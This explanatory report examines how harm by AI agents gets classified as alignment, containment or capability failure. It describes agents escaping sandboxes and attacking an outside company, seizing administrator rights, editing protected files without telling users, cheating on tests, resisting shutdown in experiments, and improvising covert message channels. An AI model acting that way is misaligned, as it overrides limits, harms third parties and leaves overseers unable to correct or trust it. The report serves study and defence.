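# Classifying harm done by goal-directed AI systems as alignment, containment or capability failure

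## How an AI agent can do harm while pursuing the task it was given

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by running commands, editing files, browsing the web or delegating work to other agents, without a human approving each step. It can cause harm that nobody asked for if, while pursuing a legitimate task, it gets past a technical barrier such as a firewall or a login and damages or exposes something that belongs to someone else.

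People describe such events as alignment, containment or capability failures. An alignment failure is harm that arises because the system was disposed to act against what its developers or users intended. A containment failure is harm that arises because the barriers and monitoring around the system did not stop an action that their designers meant them to stop. A capability failure is harm that arises from one of two nearly opposite situations. It can be a capability shortfall, where the system lacked the skill or understanding to do the task safely, or underestimated capability, where the system could do more than its developers assumed when they designed its controls. One event can fit all three categories because of how developers build, train and test agents.

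### Models, rewards and sandboxes

An agent is built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the word "scaffolding" for the extra software that lets a model plan and interact with the world. Engineers also call it the harness. It passes the model its instructions, executes the commands the model writes, and returns the results so that the model can write the next command.

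Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Investigators read it for signs of why an agent did what it did. This evidence is useful but imperfect, because the text may not accurately reflect the model's thinking. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes whether it does as an open research question.

Developers first train a model on very large collections of text, then refine it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and a numerical reward strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising results, illustrates this with a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. For mathematics and programming, developers can automate the reward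 by having a program check the answer or run a set of tests. Unless someone adds a further check, this kind of reward depends only on the result, so reaching a correct result by a forbidden method strengthens that method too.

During training and testing, an agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from the developer's other systems and the public internet. The isolation is seldom complete, because agents need things from outside. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on an intrusion by its agents describes an environment in which agents had to install software packages, and the company let them fetch the packages from an internal server. The software that provides this kind of access may contain a "zero-day", a vulnerability that its makers have not discovered and so have not repaired. Engineers can look for such flaws before an agent finds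 them, or put further barriers behind that software, but they cannot guarantee that it has none.

Tests of hacking skill make it harder to keep an agent within its limits. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the participant has to recover a piece of hidden text, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. The organizer asks the agent to break into that system while respecting the security restrictions on every other, and the flag looks the same however the agent obtained it.

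### Reward hacking and impossible tasks

Reward hacking means earning the reward or score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Many writers use the term interchangeably with a closely related one, specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) repeats their definition.

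*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) credits a formal version of this idea to Skalse and colleagues in 2022. Let P be the expected score for a way of behaving and T the value that the designers care about. The score is unhackable only if, for any two ways of behaving *a* and *b*, P(*b*) > P(*a*) guarantees T(*b*) ≥ T(*a*). This means that a change that raises the score must never lower the true value. If the owner of Dharna and colleagues' robot rewards it for reducing visible clutter, the score fails this condition, because the robot can push things into the wrong cupboards, which raises P and lowers T.

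Dharna and colleagues distinguish two sources of trouble. Sometimes the learner exploits a flaw in the reward, as the robot does with the cupboards. In other cases it does something the designers assumed was impossible in the environment. The distinction affects what to call the failure, because a flawed reward suggests a problem with the training, while a loosely constrained environment suggests a problem with the barriers.

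An agent can game a task without first practising on it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted classic safety puzzles into text and gave them to language models without training on the puzzles. The models got high visible scores but did badly on safety objectives that the score left out. Reinforcement learning on the visible score then widened the gap.

Impossible tasks can push even a capable agent toward unintended solutions, because every honest attempt fails and only unintended ones can earn a reward and be reinforced. Developers create such tasks by accident. OpenAI reports that, at the scale of its training runs, unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it difficult to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. In ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, no model had ever produced a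 correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board before and during the intrusion.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 software repairs that an agent could complete and deliberately blocked them by damaging the environment in one of twelve ways, such as making the source files read-only. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent's tool output had established what the fault was and what kind of response it required. Where only outside help could restore progress, agents collected enough evidence to establish this in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% they continued until they had used all 80 steps allowed. Every unsafe request detected, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, came after the agent had enough evidence. Giving agents a tool for handing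 the problem to a human reduced the share of runs with such late requests from 3.89% to 0.68%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the overreach to training that rewards completing the task. This remains a conjecture, because they compared existing models and did not vary the training. Agents did overreach less when the hand-off tool gave them an acceptable way to stop, which fits the conjecture.

An agent can also take an unintended route without long frustration. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models coding tasks whose visible tests no correct program could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Of 55 cheats, 16 were in the agent's first draft, before it had run any tests, and a string of earlier failures predicted cheating no better than chance. Adding one sentence that forbade the practice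 cut Sonnet's cheats on the same 60 tasks from 22 to 1. The study comes from a small independent laboratory, the analysis of timing was exploratory, and the cheats consisted of code fitted to a faulty test, which is very different from breaking out of a sandbox. Still, the results suggest that persistence is not the only way agents come to take unintended routes.

The same conduct occurs in ordinary office work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a coding agent that reached a read-only file partway through a large revision. The project's instructions included a policy on protected files. The agent removed the protection, made its edits, continued through five more files and never told the user. An agent can act this way without malice, and the same argument applies to more serious cases. According to *From Reactive Containment to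 Proactive Assurance* (2026), persistently pursuing a narrow proxy can be enough to cause severe harm when a system can discover and combine capabilities.

### One altered timestamp under three names

OpenAI's technical report describes a small example in which an agent in training was instructed to publish a post on a social media site that ran locally in the training environment. The post's "updated" time had to read noon on 22 April 2025, but the interface had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment widely, found that its web browser ran with administrator rights, used the browser to give itself the same rights, and changed the time. It received a positive reward. OpenAI mentions no harm to anyone, which makes the episode a useful example because the severity of the outcome cannot influence how it is classified.

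An alignment researcher would start with the agent's disposition. OpenAI did not want agents to seize administrator rights to finish a clerical task, but this agent did, and the reward made similar conduct more likely. On this view, the browser only provided an opportunity, and a model with the same disposition would look for another once engineers had closed that one. OpenAI's review of chains of thought gives this view some support, because it showed that out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model that later drove the intrusion. Yet the agent produced exactly the result the instruction called for, and OpenAI cites no rule against the method it used. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats the relevant question for all such cases as whether the objective and the environment specify what must remain off limits. A critic could fairly reply that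 the task's writers specified an outcome without stating its limits.

A security engineer would notice the browser first, because a program for displaying web pages rarely needs administrator rights. Applying the long-established principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its job requires, would have closed this route. This holds whatever the agent's reasons for acting, since a careless script or a human intruder could have used the same opening. The fix is also easy to verify, unlike a change in the agent's disposition. But a containment failure presupposes a barrier that somebody meant to hold, and OpenAI leaves open whether anyone had tried to keep the agent from administrator rights inside its own training environment. If nobody had, the engineer has found a missing barrier, which counts as a containment failure only under some definitions.

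A capability evaluator, who measures what models can do, would compare the episode with what the designers expected. The designers apparently assumed that the agent would work through the interface they provided, but it could also search a computer, recognise excess privileges and use them. They had underestimated its capability, which casts doubt on every control that relies on their estimate. The evaluator might equally suspect a capability shortfall, because a more discerning agent would have recognised that the task was broken and reported it. Chen and colleagues found that blocked agents in their tests nearly always had the evidence they needed, which makes simple ignorance a less likely explanation but does not rule out poor judgement about what the evidence called for.

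### The container incident of 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI described an earlier example of this pattern. It had given a capture-the-flag challenge to a research version of o1-preview that lacked the released model's additional safety training. The challenge was supposed to run in a container, a small isolated environment on a larger host machine, but a bug in the test infrastructure kept the container from starting. When the model could not connect, it searched the network and found a control interface for the host that a misconfiguration had left accessible. It briefly tried to repair the broken container, then used the interface to start a new copy with a command to print the flag, which it read in the logs.

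OpenAI classified the episode as reward hacking. It called the behaviour "benign" and within the range of troubleshooting it expected from its models, but said in the same sentence that it showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources. OpenAI also said its infrastructure had stayed secure because the design did not rely on the isolation between container and host. It rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low. In the reported tests, o1-preview solved none of the university-level challenges, with twelve attempts at each. OpenAI's account therefore included elements of an alignment failure, a containment failure and a capability failure, but nothing had happened outside the test and nobody had to choose between the three descriptions.

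The 2026 cases were far more severe. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reported that its models had treated real systems as part of a capture-the-flag exercise. These cases clearly resemble those of 2024, but *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* cautions that the published accounts cannot establish that the two companies' incidents had a common mechanism.

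When an AI agent harms an outsider, classifying the failure as one of alignment, containment or capability affects whether the developer retrains the model, rebuilds the environment or measures the model's abilities again. It also affects the argument over who is responsible for the damage. What does each classification mean, and what does it rule out? Which evidence could decide between them when all three seem to fit? Who is responsible for the harm, and what should developers and the organisations around them do to prevent another case?

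## What counts as an alignment failure

An agent that breaks a rule to finish its assigned task does what its user asked in a way its user did not want. Whether that is an alignment failure depends on the definition of alignment. Some researchers define it by what the system is trying to do, and others by what the system knows when it causes harm. Both definitions mostly lead to the same classification for a system with hostile aims of its own. They lead to different classifications for an agent that is only trying to finish its task, such as the coding agent that edited a read-only file despite a written policy and never told its user.

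### Intent alignment

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. It concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an assistant who misunderstands an instruction or fails to foresee a bad side effect is still aligned. Christiano also doesn't count techniques such as locking the system in a secure box as alignment, because they only cope with a difference between its preferences and the operator's.

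The phrase "what the operator wants" has two readings. Suppose an assistant thinks the operator likes apples and goes to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned, because it is trying to do whatever the operator wants but is wrong about what that is. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading. On the *de re* reading, the assistant is misaligned, because the operator does not want the particular thing it is trying to do. Christiano thinks the *de re* reading is defensible but likes it less, because it brings in many problems that he considers less urgent and that probably need different techniques.

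The agent's behaviour with the read-only file has two possible explanations. It may have been aligned but mistaken, judging that the user cared more about a finished revision than about the policy, or it may have been misaligned, trying to finish the revision whatever the user thought about the file. On Christiano's account, an aligned system also tries to do what the operator wants about asking questions, so it weighs the importance of the decision and its own confidence against the annoyance of an interruption. An agent that meets a written policy, could easily ask, and neither asks nor reports what it did therefore fits the second explanation better. It could still have misjudged when to ask, an error that Christiano's account allows an aligned system to make.

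Christiano calls his definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. He rejects equating a system's motive with the objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive success, but people do not generally aim to have as many descendants as possible. Critics add that whether a system is wrong about what the user wants or is pursuing something else can depend on how an observer describes the system.

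An outcome-based definition, under which a system is aligned only if it achieves what the operator wants, is too broad to help anyone decide whether to change an agent's training, its environment or the tests of its abilities. It avoids the question of motive, but it makes every harmful blunder an alignment failure, including those caused by a lack of skill.

### Faulty objectives and goal misgeneralisation

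If an agent has an unwanted disposition, its developers need to know how the agent acquired it. The most familiar explanation is a wrongly specified objective, such as one that rewards the agent for completing revisions but does not penalize it for changing protected files.

Reward hacking is not necessarily misalignment, although Fortune (2026) describes it as a type of misalignment in its report on the Hugging Face intrusion. The term describes how an agent earned its score, and an agent might earn it that way while believing that the method was allowed. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of recent incidents, also separates reward hacking and specification gaming from unauthorised action, which means exceeding the scope that someone granted. The agent that edited the protected file may have produced exactly the revision the user wanted. If so, it satisfied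 both the wording and the purpose of the task, and its only violation was exceeding its scope.

A system can also develop the wrong disposition when its reward is right. Langosco et al. (2022) and Shah et al. (2022) describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists goal misgeneralisation separately from reward hacking among the ways powerful agents might go wrong.

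Suppose a developer trains an agent on hacking exercises in which every machine it can reach belongs to the exercise. The developer wants it to learn "attack the machines in the exercise", but "attack any machine you can reach" would earn exactly the same reward on every training task. If the agent has learned the second goal, nobody will notice until someone runs it on a network connected to the outside world, where it will attack a stranger's machine as skilfully as it attacked the practice ones. Examining the training scores will not reveal the problem, because every score was correct. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the agent on more varied situations, including some where a reachable machine is off limits.

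A misgeneralised goal differs from a mistaken belief, though both can lead to the same behaviour. An agent that had learned the intended goal would also attack the stranger's machine if it thought the machine belonged to the exercise. Correcting that belief would stop this agent, but not one with the misgeneralised goal.

### Misalignment and mistakes

Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reserves "misalignment" for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Its example is a system that knows its answers are wrong but gives them confidently enough to survive human scrutiny. The paper calls harm that a system causes unknowingly a mistake, while the company's announcement, Google DeepMind (2025), refers to "accidents". The paper acknowledges that its definition of misalignment covers only a subset of what researchers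 have discussed under the heading of alignment.

The line is drawn here because misalignment and mistakes need different defences. The paper treats a misaligned AI as an adversary, so defences against it have to work even when it is acting to defeat them. A mistake involves no adversary, and ordinary safety engineering can deal with it. The paper therefore considers severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misalignment.

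It is hard to establish what an agent knew. The coding agent had received the policy on protected files, but a model can lose track of an instruction over a long session. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, a commentary written just after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company responded to earlier sandbox escapes partly by training its model to retain instructions better, which makes sense only if forgetting was part of the problem. He also reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on 12.6% of the institute's tests and Claude Mythos Preview on 7.8%, and at least half the time Sol had noticed the constraint it was violating. Those cases come close to knowing violations. In the others, the agent may not have known about the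 constraint or may never have considered it. Anthropic's labels "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" describe conduct somewhere between knowing violation and innocent error.

An agent that never considers whether anyone would object to its methods does not knowingly defy its developer, so under a definition based on knowledge, each harm it causes is a mistake. But it will keep causing such harms, and reminding it of one rule will do little to prevent the rest. If an alignment failure is instead defined as harm from an unwanted disposition, these harms are included. That seems right, because they all come from the way the agent chooses its methods.

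One way to tell a mistake from a bad disposition is to ask what the agent would have done if someone had told it plainly that the developer objected. A misunderstanding is the simplest explanation if the agent would have stopped, but it can't be the explanation if the agent would have carried on. The test has a serious gap, however, because an agent could respect every explicit limit and ignore every obvious unstated one. Such an agent would stop whenever someone gave it the relevant rule, but would still do harm wherever nobody had thought to write the rule down.

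### "It only did what it was told"

After the Hugging Face intrusion, some commentators denied that the agents had disobeyed anyone. Josh, in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a newsletter essay, wrote that the model "did exactly what it was told" and that the danger lies in machines that listen too well. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, described the attack as the most effective path to the goal that people had set. The argument has three premises, of which the last usually goes unstated:

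1. People assigned the objective, and the agent did not substitute one of its own.
2. No rule forbade the means that the agent used.
3. An agent goes wrong only if it abandons its objective or breaks a rule.

It follows that the fault lies in the instruction.

The first premise is true only if the objective is described loosely. OpenAI's testers asked the agents to solve hacking problems, and the agents looked for the solutions in another company's database. They kept to their objective if it was just to produce correct answers, but if they were supposed to work the answers out, they had replaced that objective with an easier one that would earn the same score.

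The second premise is factual, and whether it holds depends on the case. A written policy covered the read-only file. In other cases the only sign of a limit is a barrier, which can convey a prohibition without words, as a locked door in an office does. An instruction also cannot list everything it excludes. If only written limits counted, a request to tidy a folder would permit almost anything that left the folder tidy. Under Christiano's definition, an unstated limit is part of what the operator wants, so an aligned agent tries to respect it. The agent may still misjudge where the limit lies, and this error is more plausible when the limit is less obvious.

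In Ghosh's experiment, adding one sentence nearly ended Claude Sonnet 5.5's cheating. Since a written rule can have such a large effect, people who leave one out are partly responsible for what follows. But the experiment also shows that the model could do the task without cheating, and that it cheated until someone told it not to.

Mowshowitz disputes the third premise. He compares the excuse to that of someone who is told to make money, robs banks, and cannot see why anyone is upset. Everyone understands that the instruction had unstated limits. OpenAI had made clear that it did not intend the attack, and Mowshowitz considers this decisive because an agent that follows the wording of a request whatever the result is the classic case of misalignment.

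Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, disagreed in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. Krier said the best case would be that an unrestricted model had followed its instructions. His view has some merit, since better instructions can correct an agent that is too literal but may not affect an agent with a goal of its own. Mowshowitz replies that people cannot foresee every consequence of what they ask for. A system that is safe only with perfect instructions is therefore not safe in practice.

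A stronger reply to the bank robbery comparison is that a person told to make money has no permission to rob anyone, whereas these agents had permission to use methods that would be crimes in other circumstances. They were in a hacking exercise that, in OpenAI's words, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse such requests and switched off the filters that normally block high-risk activity. The agents' use of hacking methods is therefore weak evidence of their disposition.

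A closer comparison is a security tester hired to break into a company's offices who breaks into the building next door because someone there keeps a copy of the keys. The company asked for a break-in, but only at its own offices. Similarly, the instruction to attack explains why the agent was hacking, but not why it hacked an outsider. It does make a mistake about scope more plausible, because an agent in an exercise full of deliberate obstacles could take a real barrier for another part of the test. Models do attack systems other than their target. Mowshowitz mentions that this was the most common form of cheating by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in the UK institute's tests.

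In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, computer scientist Justin Cappos says of the intrusion that AI models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their developers explicitly train them otherwise. This is close to saying "it only did what it was told", but if he is right, the tendency to use any available means is a property of the trained model and will persist in its next task. Rewording the instruction for one exercise would not remove it.

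### Whose intention counts

Christiano defines alignment relative to an operator, while Google DeepMind's paper defines it relative to the developer. The choice matters a great deal once other people operate the model, but not when a company tests its own model, because the company is then both operator and developer.

Mowshowitz quotes an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked GPT-5.6 Sol which comics in a well-known online archive were suitable for children and would amuse them. The model got around the site's precautions against automated visitors, copied the archive and sorted 7,000 comics. Piper received what she had asked for, and more, but the model did what the site's owner had tried to prevent. OpenAI's wishes are less clear, since it sells a model that browses the web for people but presumably does not want it to defeat other companies' defences. Calling the model "aligned"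 or "misaligned" without saying with whom leaves out the main point of disagreement.

Lemieux and Abouzeid judge each departure relative to an audience. They record whether the rule the agent broke belonged to the user who set the task, the developer whose policy governs the model, or a third party whose systems the agent touched. They also insist that if a developer finds a departure acceptable, this shows only what the developer thinks, and the injured party may disagree.

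The third party gave the agent no instructions, so under all these definitions its wishes affect whether the agent is aligned only if the user or developer wants the agent to respect them. An agent that faithfully helps a malicious user attack someone is aligned with that user. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that this is why aligned AI of general human-like ability would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. Harm to an outsider therefore does not by itself establish an alignment failure. The agent must also have acted against what its user or developer intended, which OpenAI's own statements show in the Hugging Face case.

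### The shutdown-resistance dispute

A 2025 disagreement over whether AI models resist shutdown involved several of these definitions. For *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (July 2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a notice that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the team then told the models to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

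Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model could not both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. Palisade responded with four prompts that gave the shutdown priority. Resistance fell, but codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests when told to allow it even if the task was incomplete. When asked afterwards why they had resisted, models often said that they had needed to finish the task. Some repeated their instructions accurately and then reported doing the opposite. This looks like knowing disobedience, although the researchers warn that such explanations often do not reflect what produced the behaviour.

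Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to run a command to fetch each maths problem, then submit all its answers at the end. On the third fetch it learned that the next fetch would shut the machine down, so obeying meant never submitting anything. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted the model as compliant only if it ran the command on its very next turn. Even a quick look at the files first counted as a failure, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as resistance.

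With no advance warning, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. Compliance rose to 84% when the first message warned of a possible shutdown and told the model to allow it. In the remaining runs, the model wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress, and in 89% of those runs it also questioned whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Compliance reached 100% when the instructions stated that the shutdown took precedence over every other instruction and that the model should keep running the command. It stayed at 100% when the instructions added that a newer model would replace this one after the shutdown. The same wording produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs.

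Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the experiments point to "accident risk", meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended, and not to misalignment. But they define misalignment as a model pursuing its own agenda, independently of the user's goals, which is narrower than Christiano's definition. A model that keeps working on the user's problems after the user has told it to stop has no agenda of its own, but it may well not be trying to do what the user wants. Much of the dispute comes from this difference in definitions. Both sides can accept that the models were mainly driven to complete a task. When that drive comes at the expense of other instructions, it is an alignment failure under Christiano's definition and possibly an accident under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's.

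One objection from readers of the Google DeepMind post was that the warning had never been very ambiguous. They compared it to a teacher telling you to take a maths quiz and to give up your pen if anyone comes for it, in which case you would not hide the pen. The researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. A player who is told that taking the key will end the game early would reasonably suspect that getting the key anyway is the puzzle. This suspicion appears often in Gemini's chains of thought, which supports the reply.

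The other objection was that obedience to an explicit order does not show that the order had been unclear before. The model may have worked out that a shutdown would obstruct its task and given more weight to the new instruction. The same reasoning would then lead it to other harmful shortcuts, and nobody can forbid all of them in advance. One investigator answered that a goal a model takes from its instructions is much less dangerous than one it carries between sessions, because a user can limit the first kind with a further instruction. The 100% figure is more reassuring if a general instruction to respect the user's intent would work as well as one that mentions shutdown by name, but the experiment did not test that.

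Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later extended the test to thirteen models, and that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling the models to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Clarifying that the shutdown mattered more than the current task left Grok 4 at 67%. The strictest wording, which put shutdown above "literally any other instruction", cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. Futurism quotes Palisade's conclusion that removing ambiguity from the instructions often does not eliminate resistance.

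Thorstad doubts that the findings support larger fears about catastrophe. He points out that they come from a single task with no significant harm at stake, and that the problems remaining after clarification were largely with one of the thirteen models. Small differences in wording also had large effects. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's clarified prompts were less effective than their own, even in their own environment. When a commenter on Palisade's first post rewrote its prompt as a scoring rule that gave the model points for allowing the shutdown, codex-mini's resistance fell to one run in 100.

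Misunderstanding explains most of the behaviour of o3 and GPT-5, but so would a habit of disregarding limits until someone spells them out. It is a much weaker explanation for Grok 4, which resisted in most runs even after the instruction addressed the conflict. Some wording does work, but that should only partly reassure ordinary users, who do not test a prompt a thousand times before relying on it.

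### Shutdown tests on 2026 models

An agent may also reasonably doubt whether a request to stop comes from its operator or was planted by an attacker. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) removed this ambiguity by letting the agent check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. The researchers took recordings of 150 coding tasks, including 50 sessions of real developers' work, and inserted requests to stop, in six wordings, at ten points in each recording. They ran 63,000 tests across seven models.

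The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 1.4% on the developers' sessions and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The researchers also ran a smaller Terminal-Bench test without the signature check, and another in which they hid a false request to stop in a file or query result that the agent would read.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a false request |
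|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A raw rate of resistance can be misleading, as the results for Fable 5 show. Fable 5 ignored 23% of the requests to stop that it could not verify and none that it could. It also ignored 31 of the 32 false requests, which is what its operator would want. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine request, but anyone who could insert a sentence into its files could usually stop it too.

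A response best fits an alignment failure when the agent confirmed that the request was genuine and still did not stop. Such cases made up 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions, 25.1% on the programming tasks and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench, but less than 1% of all tests in each setting. For instance, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted its finished repair. Some of these failures may be trivial, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses from the developers' sessions the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

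A separate model sorted the reasons that agents gave. Agents cited putting the task first in 12.0% of non-compliant responses on the programming tasks, 22.0% on Terminal-Bench and 25.8% in the developers' sessions. Sometimes the request itself increased the urgency. When warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply the fix quickly before the budget ran out. But 52.1% of the non-compliant responses on the programming tasks gave no justification, and Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons do not establish an agent's motivation.

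The tests also covered only agents pursuing assigned goals, so they cannot show how a model would respond to shutdown if it had acquired its own goal in training. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as perfectly compliant. Other experiments come closer to misalignment in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's narrow sense. In a University of California study that Fortune (2026) described in April, models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty or might be generally averse to harming other agents. If no assigned task called for this conduct, obedience to instructions would not explain it.

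## What counts as a containment failure

Researchers ran the shutdown experiments to find out why models kept working after someone had told them to stop. Computer security engineers instead limit what an unreliable program can do, and those limits should hold whatever causes its behavior. When the program does damage, they look for the limit that should have stopped it.

Calling damage a containment failure assumes that someone intended the barriers to stop it, and sometimes no one did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in its *Incident Report* (2026) how one of its agents tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

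### Confinement and least privilege

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer could stop somebody else's program from leaking the private data it processes. The program might copy the data into a file for its owner to read later. If the customer prevents that, the program might encode a few digits in the bill, because the owner receives a copy. It might also work in bursts, so that another program on the same computer could read a message in the machine's changing speed. Lampson called channels like this last one covert, because nobody designed them to carry information.

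A program is easy to confine if it is forbidden to call any other program, but Lampson considered this rule impractical. He proposed instead that if a confined program calls an untrusted one, the second must be confined too. Agents that OpenAI was testing in 2026 showed how a shared service can undermine this kind of confinement. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* recounts that the agents used a package server as a message board and, after engineers rebuilt the server, made a new board out of directory names. Lampson was concerned with leaks, but an agent can also do damage. On a network the two problems overlap, because a message that carries data out can also change something where it arrives.

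Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its job requires, which limits what it can do if it misbehaves. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the standard statement of the principle, which covers users as well as programs, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They combined it with the rule that a system should refuse any access nobody has explicitly granted. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* extends the principle to an agent's tools, computing budget, running time and number of parallel copies, because a larger allowance lets agents search longer and more widely for a way out. Applying the principle requires knowing in advance what the job needs, which is easy for a program that prints invoices but hard for an agent that has to work out its own method.

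Security engineers also expect any single sandbox to be breached eventually, so they place several barriers in layers. This is why OpenAI's infrastructure stayed secure in the container incident of 2024. Suppose that each of three barriers stops 90% of attempts and that they fail independently. Then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one attempt in a thousand, gets through all three. But if all three accept the same password, a single theft opens them all. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* therefore suggests rating containment by its weakest part, A = min(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ), where each *b* is a score from 0 to 1 for one part, such as network control, credentials or monitoring. The scores depend on judgement, so the formula is more useful for finding the weak point in a design than for predicting how often agents will get out.

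### Broken, misconfigured, missing and ignored barriers

An agent can break a barrier by exploiting a vulnerability that nobody knew about. OpenAI's agents did this when they used flaws in the package server to reach the internet. This is the clearest kind of containment failure because the barrier existed and its designers meant it to hold. The remedy is to decide beforehand how much else will depend on that one barrier.

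Other barriers are planned but not actually in place. Anthropic's models reached real systems because an outside company had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models that they had no connection. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* describes a similar case from May 2026, in which Google's Gemini accessed three real organisations during a test by the company Irregular. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used publicly exposed credentials in the other two. Google said that the model had believed the sites were in scope and that it stopped each time, though only after it had got in. These agents did not have to defeat anything to get online, so their getting online is not evidence that they could break out or wanted to. What they did next needs a separate explanation. Telling a model that it has no connection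 does not block traffic, so the repair for a misconfigured barrier is to test the connection before and during every run.

Sometimes nobody built a barrier. The browser that ran with administrator rights in OpenAI's training environment may be an example, and AISI's open internet connection is a clearer one. In such cases an investigator will find no broken part, because any fault lies in an earlier decision about what to build.

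Monitoring can also work without anyone acting on its warnings. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected port scanning, in which a program checks which services on a network will answer, but nobody stopped the evaluation. A company team had seen disallowed internet access a month earlier. After the agents caused an outage, responders removed the compromised software and revoked credentials, then let cyber evaluations resume before anyone had connected these events. More sensors would have helped little. OpenAI needed a rule for stopping a run when certain signals appeared, and a person with the authority to apply it.

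The Hugging Face intrusion followed both broken barriers and ignored warnings, so an engineer cannot work out what to repair just from knowing that it was a containment failure. Later reviews can also fail, as when Anthropic's check of 141,006 test sessions missed a fourth incident. The company found it only when it examined sessions that the check had left out.

### Secure against whom?

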